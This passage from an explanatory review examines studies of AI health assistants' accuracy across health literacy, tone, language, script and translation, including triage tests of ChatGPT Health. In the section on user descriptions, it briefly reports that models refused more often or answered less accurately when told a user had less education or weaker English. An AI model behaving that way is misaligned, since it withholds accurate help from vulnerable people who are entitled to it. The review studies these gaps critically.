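A score of 1 means equal accuracy for every version, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.9959. However, a score close to 1 can still mean a sizable gap. If accuracy were 70% for low-literacy wording and 83% for the other four versions, the score would be about 0.94, but low-literacy users would get 13 more wrong answers in every hundred. The score also does not reflect which group does worse, and a model that was wrong equally often for everyone would score 1.

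Multiple-choice questions can't reveal thin answers, because the model only has to pick an option. In *DischargeSim*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used conversations instead. They had 18 models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients who varied in health literacy, education and emotional style. GPT-4o mini played the patients, and the cases came from 49 real discharge notes. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the conversations, and its preferences matched those of two clinicians about 80% of the time.

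The models communicated better with patients of high literacy, and better with college graduates than with people who had not attended high school. They gave these patients clearer, warmer explanations and used better teaching strategies. Scores for factual accuracy and completeness in the written summaries hardly changed, whereas Xu and colleagues found omissions. Among six Qwen models, the bigger ones tended to have a wider literacy gap, so greater capability does not automatically close it.

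But some of the gap in the grades may come from how GPT-4o mini played the patient. If a simulated patient gives short, confused replies, the transcript will be less fluent even when the assistant explains things patiently and carefully. GPT-4o mini's portrayal of a person with low health literacy may also be based more on stereotype than on real patients.

### Tone and the urgency of advice

The largest effects of wording appear when older models decide how much care someone needs. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five models, including GPT-4o, on three yes-or-no decisions: whether a patient should manage at home, whether they should see someone in person, and whether they need a test or referral. GPT-4o was also used to rewrite the cases, swapping or removing the patient's gender or making the tone more emphatic or more uncertain.

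With the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). To exclude rewrites that had changed the correct medical advice, the researchers then looked only at cases where the majority of physicians gave the same advice for both versions. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with the rewritten wording, Llama 3.3's by 3.5, Qwen2.5's by 13.0 and a small DeepSeek model's by 14.2. The accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, fell by only 1.3 points, but it was the lowest to begin with.

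Physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point on the same cases, a result more or less guaranteed by keeping only the cases where physicians' advice stayed the same. The drops in the models' accuracy are better evidence, because they show that models changed their advice when most physicians saw no reason to.

Less certain wording led models to recommend too much care in some cases and too little in others. One patient had stomach pain and had eaten something spicy. When the message sounded less certain, all five models recommended a test that the physicians thought unnecessary. Another patient reported a week of pain and difficulty swallowing during cancer treatment. When that message sounded less certain, four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and tests, which the physicians thought the patient needed. Across the benchmark, most models recommended unnecessary care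 more often than physicians did, and the changes in wording often made this worse.

In contrast, an earlier study by the same MIT group, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), found that models recommended less care when patient messages were altered. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the four models, including GPT-4, advised patients to manage at home 7 to 9% more often for all nine kinds of altered message. The changes included typos and extra spaces, meant to imitate messages from people with limited English or little experience of technology. Companies have since replaced those models, and the direction of the error can reverse between one set of models and another, so these results don't show that today's assistants tell people who make typos to stay at home.

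### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. The team wrote one version of each scenario with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs or lab results. It then ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance or transport, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down, which produced 960 answers.

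ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Three physicians set the right level using published guidelines. In half the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels because either was reasonable.

In the clear-cut cases, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more urgent care than needed in about 65% of answers for people who could have stayed at home.

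The headline 52% under-triage rate rests on only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the asthma case it identified an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that if details such as race and gender barely change the answers, running a case 16 times is far from running 16 separate tests. The 28 asthma errors are therefore closer to one repeated mistake than to 28 separate ones.

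Reviewers prompted the team to add four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Pooling the two sets would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. The rate depends almost entirely on which emergencies the testers choose, so neither figure is an estimate of how often real users with emergencies get bad advice. The more useful finding is that ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies but missed one that was still developing.

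### What the stated circumstances changed

Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's recommendations, but the test was too small to rule out a large effect of race. The estimated odds of under-triage were 1.96 times as high for Black patients, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53.

A friend or relative who played the symptoms down affected the answers only in borderline cases. The share of answers that moved to a different level of care rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw percentages give a ratio of only about 4.5, and the published one is probably higher because it compares answers within the same case.

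Either way, the odds ratio makes the danger sound greater than it was. With the comment, ten more of every hundred ChatGPT Health answers changed, but few answers were dangerous. Of the 40 borderline answers that shifted, with or without the comment, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Both levels were usually acceptable in these cases, and only 3 of 480 borderline answers fell below the minimum that the physicians considered safe.

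Clinical findings made a much bigger difference than any of these. Accuracy in the clear-cut cases rose from 54.6% when the message contained only symptoms and history to 77.9% when it also contained findings such as vital signs or lab results. Most of the improvement came from cases where the person could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of these cases without the findings and 34% with the findings. Under-triage of emergencies was slightly more common with the findings, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

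This could put people with poor access to clinicians at a disadvantage even if an assistant ignores everything they say about insurance or transport. Someone who hasn't seen a doctor in three years has only symptoms to describe, not the blood results that someone who saw a doctor last week might paste into the chat. In this test, when the problem was minor enough to manage at home, a message with only symptoms and history nearly always got advice to seek unnecessary care.

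Irrelevant findings could also remove a safeguard. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone may be at risk of suicide. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no lab results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. The team added more scenarios, for a total of 14 cases, and the banner appeared in only four. It appeared less reliably when the person had thought of a method than in one scenario where they had not.

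### Did the format cause the failures?

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continually updates the model. The first objection has some force, because the prompts imposed rules under which a nurse might also do badly. ChatGPT Health had to give a single letter from A to D and a confidence score, rely only on the information in the message, and choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first.

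*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examines this objection with five leading models and 17 scenarios, comparing the constrained prompts with messages written the way patients write. It also describes work on models whose internals researchers can inspect. Features related to medicine were active while these models read the case but inactive when they picked a lettered option. This suggests that picking an option may rely less on those features than writing an answer does.

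Free-text answers do not always improve results, however. In one of the paper's own comparisons, natural messages with free-text answers did slightly worse than the original format, while natural messages with a forced choice did best. A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), uses all 60 cases and tests every combination of structured or natural messages with letter or free-text answers, which is the right way to separate the effect of the message style from that of the answer format.

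These experiments test models under different formats and do not repeat the original test on a newer ChatGPT Health. The closest to a retest is the Mount Sinai team's own set of textbook emergencies, from late January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team plans to evaluate updated versions and test languages other than English.

### Studies that state race, income or education

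Ramaswamy contrasts the lack of a significant race effect with earlier evidence of bias in general-purpose models from Omar, Soffer and colleagues' *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). That study gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, with and without labels describing the patient. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as having high incomes. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black or homeless than for unlabelled patients with the same symptoms.

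This is compatible with the ChatGPT Health result. With well over a million answers, Omar and colleagues could detect differences that a test with 960 answers would almost certainly miss. They asked about scans and procedures as well as urgency, and a model could rate two patients as equally urgent but offer only one of them a scan. However, their cases describe patients as a clinician would, and few people begin a health question by stating their income.

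In *LLM targeted underperformance disproportionately impacts vulnerable users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave models a short description of the user before asking factual questions. The models tended to answer less accurately, or to refuse more often, when the description mentioned less education or weaker English. Most of the questions were not medical, and the models are now old. The test is worth repeating on health questions with current models, because an assistant that stores earlier conversations may already have a user's education and job on record.

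### How much these effects matter

The less educated group in the Pew survey uses assistants less, so its harm per user would have to be about 1.9 times that of the more educated group to outweigh the difference in use. Wording contributes almost nothing towards that ratio on exam questions, where GPT-5.4-mini got 17.6% of the low-literacy versions wrong and 17.1% of the educated ones, a ratio of 1.03.

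The results on omissions are harder to convert into an estimate of harm, because nobody has measured how many of the omissions could hurt someone. The pairs most likely to include harmful omissions are those in which the answer to the plainer question scored at least two points worse. Someone who asked 50 low-risk questions a year in plain language would get one or two such answers, and would get better answers to some of their other questions than if they had used technical language.

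Triage decisions by older models are the exception. If a model is right 90% of the time, a 3.6-point drop in accuracy raises its error rate by more than a third, and a 13-point drop more than doubles it. But those drops came from changes in tone and gender, and there is no good reason to think that people with low health literacy write more emphatically than others.

Rewritten questions may also be a poor match for how real people write. To show GPT-4o how to add emphasis, Gourabathina and colleagues gave it the example "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", which hardly anyone would write. Xu and colleagues collected 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The models that left out more in the experiment also tended to leave out more when answering these posts. That supports the ranking of the models, but it can't show that real people with low health literacy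 get less complete answers, because nobody measured the posters' literacy.

Rewriting a question can exaggerate the effect of wording if the new version changes what is being asked or relies on stereotypes. It can also understate the gap between real groups, because every version keeps all the medical facts, while real people leave some out. The understatement is probably the bigger problem. Adding clinical findings changed ChatGPT Health's accuracy by 23 points, while switching between low-literacy and educated wording changed GPT-5.4-mini's by half a point. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the size of the gap suggests that what people include matters much more than how they phrase it.

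In a better experiment, researchers would measure participants' health literacy, show them all the same illness on video, and have them write their own questions. Clinicians could then grade the answers without knowing who had asked. To separate the effect of wording from that of missing facts, the researchers could add the missing facts to each question without changing the person's wording, and see how much of the gap in grades remained.

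### Telling the model to keep the content constant

Xu and colleagues tested a remedy that any company could easily add to its assistant. They gave the model a standing instruction to adapt its language to the user but keep the medical facts, warnings and next steps the same, then reran all 4,320 prompts.

Omission scores fell by 0.18 points for Claude (about 8%), 0.13 for Qwen (about 6%), 0.06 for Llama and 0.03 for GPT-5.4, and rose by 0.05 for DeepSeek. Advice about next steps improved in all five models. Claude's drop in omissions was larger than its literacy gap of 0.15, so if the instruction helped all wordings equally, a plain question with it would get a slightly fuller answer than a technical question without it. But the published changes are averages over all wordings, so they don't show whether the gap narrowed. If the instruction helped technical questions more than plain ones,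 the average could fall while the gap widened.

DeepSeek's omission score got worse in 21% of answers and better in 16%. In one answer about hives, DeepSeek added warning signs and advice on when to get emergency help but dropped the explanation of how the allergic reaction works. That answer scored worse, although most people with hives would prefer it. The instruction may be partly responsible, because it rules out adding complex explanations of mechanisms to simple, low-risk questions, and leaving them out worsens the omission score.

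The instruction also discourages follow-up questions. Models are supposed to give a general answer first and ask at most one or two questions at the end, only if they are truly necessary. That makes sense for questions about vaccines, but it could make models less likely to ask about the medical history of someone who has described a symptom vaguely. Failing to ask about the patient's history was already the most common fault that Draelos and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues tested only low-risk questions, so their results can't show whether the instruction makes this fault worse.

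### Rewriting the question automatically

Jin and colleagues built a system that rewrites each message in clearer, more clinical language before the main model sees it, and adds standard guidance on reasoning. For example, it changed "3 HIV medicines" to "three-drug antiretroviral regimen", and sorted a long, disorganised account into history, medications and examination findings.

Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.4% on the low-literacy versions, and by 1.1 points on the everyday versions, 0.7 on the educated versions and 0.5 on the prompt engineer versions. The gap between the low-literacy and prompt engineer versions halved to 0.5 points. No difference between versions was statistically significant afterwards, but this is weaker evidence of success than it sounds, because only one difference had been significant before, and only barely.

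The reasoning guidance may explain much of the improvement. Adding reasoning instructions to the original exam questions raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Jin and colleagues did not report testing the guidance alone on the low-literacy versions, which would have shown how much the rewriting contributed.

The test was also easier than real use would be. GPT-5.5 had made the low-literacy versions by translating exam questions into plain language while keeping every clinical fact, so the rewriting system only had to translate them back. A real message may be ambiguous, and a rewriter that turns "my sugar medicine" into the name of a particular drug could introduce an error that the user never sees. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can drop details or add unsupported interpretations. An assistant could reduce that risk by asking the user to confirm its version of the question, but a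 clinical rewrite would be hardest to check for people who struggle with medical language. Rewriting also can't recover symptoms the user leaves out, such as chest pain spreading to the arm.

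## Errors in languages other than English

Xu and colleagues found that most models answered Chinese questions more fully than English ones, so people who ask in a language other than English do not always get worse answers. The quality of an answer depends largely on the language and the task.

Models usually interpret questions correctly in widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese, because they have been trained on a great deal of text in them. But their advice may be suited to the country where most speakers of the language live, even if the user lives elsewhere. Much less text is available in Hausa and Zulu, so a model may misinterpret symptoms described in these languages, use the wrong medical term or even reply in a different language.

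Other people ask in a second language that they write poorly. The model works well in that language but receives a vague or incomplete question, and the person may misread a good answer. Some people want an English document, such as hospital instructions, translated into their own language. If the original is correct, any error comes from the translation.

### Which languages have caught up

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 medical test items in each of nine languages. Software translated the items from English, and two medical experts fluent in both languages then checked each one. The researchers tested 14 models. The table shows the share of the 300 multiple-choice questions that each of four models answered correctly.

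| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 88% | 85% | 87% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 90% | 86% | 84% | 87% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75% | 73% | 71% | 71% | 39% | 16% |

The three commercial models now score as well in Spanish as in English. Their scores are within two or three points of English in German and Portuguese, and at most about five points lower in Chinese and Japanese. Performance in Chinese has probably improved, since *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 did significantly worse on exam questions in Chinese than in English, but not in Spanish. Results for Thai and Swahili vary by model, and differences of three or four points could be due to chance.

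The commercial models still gave between 1.4 and 2.4 times as many wrong answers in Zulu as in English. These ratios are much larger than the 1.03 for low-literacy wording on exam questions. Qwen2.5, an older model that anyone can download, did no better in Zulu than guessing.

The best models' results are more encouraging for written answers. GPT-5.4's answers scored an average of 4.31 out of 5 in the six languages with the most text, and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. All eight open or specialised medical models scored lower in those three languages than in the other six. But another model graded the answers, and the researchers compared its grades with those of medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, so its grades in Swahili and Zulu were unchecked. In Japanese, the grader and the experts hardly agreed.

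Bad translations of the questions can also distort the scores. When experts corrected the machine translations, scores on the multiple-choice and similar tasks shifted by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu, about the same as the gap between English and Zulu for Gemini and GPT-5.4. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect across 56 models, most of them from 2025. Widely used languages lagged behind English on questions originally written in English, but differed much less from one another on questions originally written in Spanish. Some of English's apparent advantage probably comes from testing other languages with translated questions. But translation can't easily explain the large gaps that nearly all 56 models showed in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. HealMed does not cover Wolof or Yoruba, so it can't show whether newer models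 have closed those two gaps.

### Small models in Hausa

People with poor internet access may use small models that run on a laptop or a clinic's own computer. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) put 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and Hausa, to five such models and one large Gemini model. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

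The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. The raters marked 5% of the small models' English answers as harmful, compared with 25% or 38% of their Hausa answers, depending on whether an unintelligible or evasive answer counts as harmful in itself.

Oladimeji and colleagues present convincing evidence that the small models' scores collapsed in Hausa. They conclude that the problem lies with small models and not with Hausa, because the large model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. However, service errors removed many of the large model's answers. The published averages are possible only if it supplied eight of the 128 answers, all about tuberculosis and four of them in Hausa. Four answers are far too few to show that a large model is safe in Hausa.

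### Indian languages in Roman letters

A benchmark in correctly written Hindi may not reflect how people type Hindi on a phone. Many use Roman letters, as in "Khane me kya kya le skte hai" ("What can one eat?"). *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using Roman script affects triage, with WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to a maternal health organisation in India.

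The sample contained 3,153 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. The six South Asian languages accounted for 1,774 messages in Roman script and 1,058 in native scripts. Human annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. In a check on 200 messages, two sets of labels agreed 87.5% of the time. Eight models then chose among the same three labels, using written rules and a list of emergency symptoms.

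The main measure is weighted F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases in a category or wrongly includes others. The better models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 1 to 8 points lower on Roman-script messages than on native-script ones. The gap was largest in Nepali, at up to 24 points.

People who type in Roman letters might also ask different questions or give less detail. To control for this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts of each language, keeping the content the same. The Roman versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average, so the script itself causes at least some of the gap.

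The kinds of error matter more than the overall score. The table shows how four of the better models labelled the real messages.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Roman script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Too vague to tell | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
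| Non-emergency | Too vague to tell | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |

Models recognised about the same share of emergencies in both scripts. The most dangerous mistake, treating an emergency as a non-emergency, was less common in Roman script. Most of the extra errors came from models wrongly classifying messages as too vague. If an assistant responds by asking what the person means, a user with a routine question loses a minute. The delay could matter for a woman who is bleeding, but a follow-up question is still much safer than reassurance.

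Models sometimes understood a message but still chose the wrong label. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine Qwen3-32B's written reasoning in cases it had mislabeled. GPT-5.1 judged that Qwen3-32B had understood the message in 73% of these cases for Roman-script Hindi, but only 19% for Kannada.

One attempted remedy was to convert Roman-script messages to native script. When GPT-4o did this for every message and reasoned step by step before choosing a label, the share of emergencies it recognised fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When it did so only for messages it had first found too vague, the share rose to 69.3%. This is another reason to be cautious about systems that automatically rewrite every question.

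### The estimate of two million errors

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly two million extra triage errors at this one organisation:

**41 million people × 56% using Roman script × 8.6% extra errors ≈ 2 million**

The 41 million figure counts everyone the organisation's programmes have reached since 2014. The calculation assumes each of them sends one message to an AI triage system, although the study ran models on old messages and no patient received their output. The 56% is the share of sampled messages written in Roman script. The researchers chose the sample to cover every language, so the share among all messages, or all users, could be quite different.

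The calculation treats an average fall in performance of 8.6% as 8.6 additional errors per hundred messages, but a fall in weighted F1 is not the same as a rise in the error rate. The better models also lost less than 8.6% on average. Claude lost about three points, which by the same arithmetic would give around 700,000 errors. Most of those errors would be labelling a message too vague, so neither total measures the number of people harmed.

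### The same symptoms in six languages

A model can understand a message equally well in two languages and still give different advice. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient was 38 and had blurred vision, morning nausea, occasional spots before the eyes and a two-week headache that painkillers did not help. These symptoms can have a minor cause or be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull. The model had to rate their severity and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times, then repeated the test with an added sentence saying the patient was in the United States.

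| Language | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, US location given |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Average severity ratings were almost identical, from 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language and bases its advice on that country's customs, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. Two other tests support this. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the emergency-room rate from 30% to 7%, and placing them in Mumbai cut it to zero. When the model first translated the Japanese message into English, the rate rose from zero to 37%, so the Japanese text had kept the important symptoms.

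The guess about location can't be the whole explanation. If language mattered only because it suggested a country, naming the country should have made the six rates roughly equal. Instead they ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. Perhaps the model treats a mention of the United States in a Chinese message as a sign that the patient is a traveller or has nowhere else to go, but the experiment can't test that.

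The experiment is also small, with one author, one model and one set of symptoms. Thirty runs of one message do not show whether another natural way of describing the headache in Hindi would also get 0%. No independent native speakers or clinicians checked that the six messages were equivalent, and no doctors said what the right advice was. The difference between 0% and 30% is too large to be random variation between runs, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate for Hindi or English speakers in general.

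### Is guessing the country an error?

Some medical advice has to depend on where the person is, because emergency numbers, medicine names and screening ages differ between countries. Even the tools for judging fracture risk in osteoporosis differ between the United States and German-speaking countries, according to Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. An assistant that gave everyone American advice would be consistent, but its advice would often be wrong for people in other countries.

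Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers should be the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% of those in Germany preferred consistency, while 57% of those in the United States preferred adaptation. The forced choice leaves out a position that many people might hold, that answers should fit the person's location but language is a bad way to determine it. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Buenos Aires or rural Oaxaca, as Bui and colleagues point out, or from Los Angeles.

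An assistant's judgment of how dangerous a symptom is should not depend on the country, but its advice on where to seek care can. Gemini's answers in Wong's experiment roughly fit this pattern, giving the same severity but different places to seek care. However, the model never mentioned location in its reasoning, so users could not notice and correct a wrong guess about where they were. Whether the resulting advice is a consequential error depends on how long the person would wait for care. "See a doctor" may be fine where a clinic will see the patient that afternoon, but dangerous where the first appointment is in three weeks.

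The guess is most likely to be wrong for immigrants. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco who doesn't mention living there could get advice suited to India. If they state their location or the app supplies it, the advice might instead be too cautious, since Gemini then chose the emergency room 73% of the time, compared with 40% for an English speaker. An unnecessary visit would be expensive for an immigrant without insurance. The experiment therefore shows that the advice immigrants get can change sharply because of one sentence they might not think to include, but not that it is consistently too cautious or not cautious enough.

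An assistant could ask where the person is. It could also give advice that works in any country, such as seeing a doctor today, or going to an emergency department if that is impossible.

### Writing in a second language

There is less direct evidence about people who ask in a language they write poorly. The MIT experiment with typos and extra spaces comes closest, but it used older models, and typos are a small part of the problem. Someone who knows the English word "pain" may not know "throbbing" or "numb", and may leave those symptoms out.

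The results for Spanish and Chinese suggest that speakers of these languages would often do better to ask a leading assistant in their first language and say which country they are in. The choice is harder for a Zulu speaker with passable English. Researchers could test which language gets better answers by having bilingual people describe the same illness in both and asking clinicians to compare the responses. They would also need to check what each person understood, because a correct answer in English may not help someone who can't read it well.

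### Translated discharge instructions

Patients leaving hospital usually get written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional and machine translations of 34 real sets of these instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into four languages. The machine translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation program and not a chatbot. Other professional translators, who did not know which version was which, scored 148 sections of 30 to 80 words each. An error was clinically significant if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

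| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions with at least one, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Some errors would confuse readers more than endanger them, such as a translation that warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation. Others were more serious. One translation told parents to check the position of a test tube before each feed, instead of the feeding tube in their child's nose, and another left out the instruction to take rescue medication.

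In Spanish, the program matched the professionals when the translations were compared section by section. Across whole sets of instructions, eight had an error against four. That difference could be due to chance, but with only 34 sets, the study could also have missed a real difference. The professional translations were far from perfect, especially in Chinese.

Chatbots may translate better than Azure did. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports that ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations into Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, while Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each produced some. Most differences in overall scores were not statistically significant. In a small pilot, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), reviewers found Claude Sonnet's Spanish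 clinically acceptable and flagged one case for regional vocabulary.

*Beyond translation*, a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%, and up to 6% of sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error. The Chinese result looks much better than Azure's 52% of sections with a significant error, but part of the gap arises because one figure counts sentences and the other counts sections. If one sentence in ten contains an error and errors fall independently, about a third of four-sentence sections will contain at least one. Patients need the whole page to be right, and the chance of that is lower than the accuracy per sentence.

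### Compared with an interpreter or with nothing

The case for relying on AI alone is weak in languages other than Spanish when a qualified person is available. Speech may be even harder to translate than text. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026) reports many clinically significant errors when the app interpreted real conversations in a clinic, though the sample was small. US rules require a human to review machine translations of critical medical documents, but they do not stop a patient from pasting the English page into a chatbot at home.

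The patient's alternative is often a page in English, because a professional written translation may not be ready before the family goes home. According to Martos and colleagues, these translations commonly take several days, and even the fastest services need 90 to 120 minutes.

Studies of patients who went without professional language help are hard to interpret, because many such patients get help elsewhere or don't need it. In *Impact of language concordant care on comprehension and adherence* (2026), 40 of 43 hospital patients who preferred another language said they had understood instructions on preventing infection. The other three had neither an interpreter nor a relative to help. A study summarised in *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* found that most patients with limited English understood their medicines poorly after leaving hospital. Those who relied on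 family or friends to interpret understood less, while those with no interpreter did about as well as English speakers, presumably because many spoke enough English to manage.

None of these studies compared patients given an AI translation with patients given only the English page, which is the comparison that matters most for someone at home with a chatbot. For a Spanish speaker who can't read English, the translation is almost certainly better, since 93% of its sections had no clinically significant error. In Somali, where 92% of sections had such an error, Azure's translation could easily be worse than no translation. This is because someone with only the English page knows they can't read it and may look for help.

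How easily readers can spot a bad translation also matters. Azure's Somali scored 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so many readers would probably realise something was wrong. Its Chinese and Vietnamese scored about 3, closer to the professionals' 3.9 and 3.7, so readers may find those errors harder to notice.

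## How people read, check and act on an answer

The same bad answer can hurt one reader and leave another unharmed, depending on whether they understand it, doubt it and act on it. These steps determine the share of errors that people act on and part of the catch rate. Low health literacy could raise the risk at each step, or sometimes lower it. Someone who finds medical text difficult may miss a warning, but may also be quicker to ring a pharmacist before acting.

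Suppose a man has been dizzy for two days and asks an assistant why. He started new blood pressure tablets last week, and they are probably the cause.

### What he mentions

A user who doesn't know that tablets can cause dizziness has no reason to mention the ones he takes. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed 33 American adults while they used experimental chatbots to explore their own health questions. One participant said that working out how much information to give was sometimes one of their main difficulties.

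Low health literacy probably makes it harder to describe a health problem to an assistant, because it helps to know which facts matter. But it might occasionally be an advantage. A man with no theory about his dizziness may mention everything, including the tablets he takes, while someone convinced he has an ear infection may ask only about his ears.

### What the assistant asks back

A pharmacist would ask whether he had started any new medicines. Sayres and colleagues at Google tested how often an assistant asks such questions and how people respond. They had 130 American adults discuss their own health questions with two chatbots in random order. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash with no special instructions, and the other was a version the team had trained to ask for missing details. In the conversations that participants chose to share, 90% of ordinary Gemini's first replies contained no question,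 while 88% of the modified version's contained a specific one.

Conversations about symptoms lasted about five turns with the modified version and just over three with ordinary Gemini. Participants rated the modified version as more helpful and better tailored to them, but showed no clear preference for using it in future. The ratings measure satisfaction, so they can't show whether anyone got more accurate information. The modified version also displayed its questions in a separate column from its answer, and this layout may explain some of the difference.

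People overlook questions buried in long answers. In the first round of interviews, nearly everyone answered the chatbot's questions. In the second round, the chatbot wrote longer answers and put its questions in different places, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Some had not noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

*CARE-Bench* (2026) includes a more recent example much like the man's. In May 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 answered a message from someone who was dizzy. The user needed to supply a missing detail next, but ChatGPT asked for it at the very end of the answer, where a dizzy reader could easily miss it. One answer doesn't show how common the problem is.

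Long answers probably cause the most trouble for people who read slowly. A chatbot that asks one short question at a time might therefore help people with low health literacy most, since they also learn from each question what matters. Sayres and colleagues could have roughly checked this, because they asked participants how confident they were filling out medical forms, the same question the Australian survey of ChatGPT use used to identify limited health literacy. However, they report satisfaction only for all 130 people together. The participants were also fairly well equipped to handle long answers, since 61% had a degree and 61% were "extremely confident" with forms.

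### What he understands

Even if the assistant correctly tells him to speak to a pharmacist today, and to get emergency help if he faints, he still has to understand the answer. The American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health recommend writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade reading level, according to *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*.

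A lower reading level may not be enough by itself to improve understanding. *The Readability Study* (2024) randomly assigned 2,235 Australian adults to read about sciatica and knee osteoarthritis at a grade 8, 10, 12 or 14 level. Average knowledge scores afterwards were almost identical, between 8.9 and 9.1. People with high health literacy scored higher than those with low health literacy, and the easier versions did not narrow the gap. About 630 participants had low health literacy, so the trial had a reasonable chance of detecting a large benefit for them.

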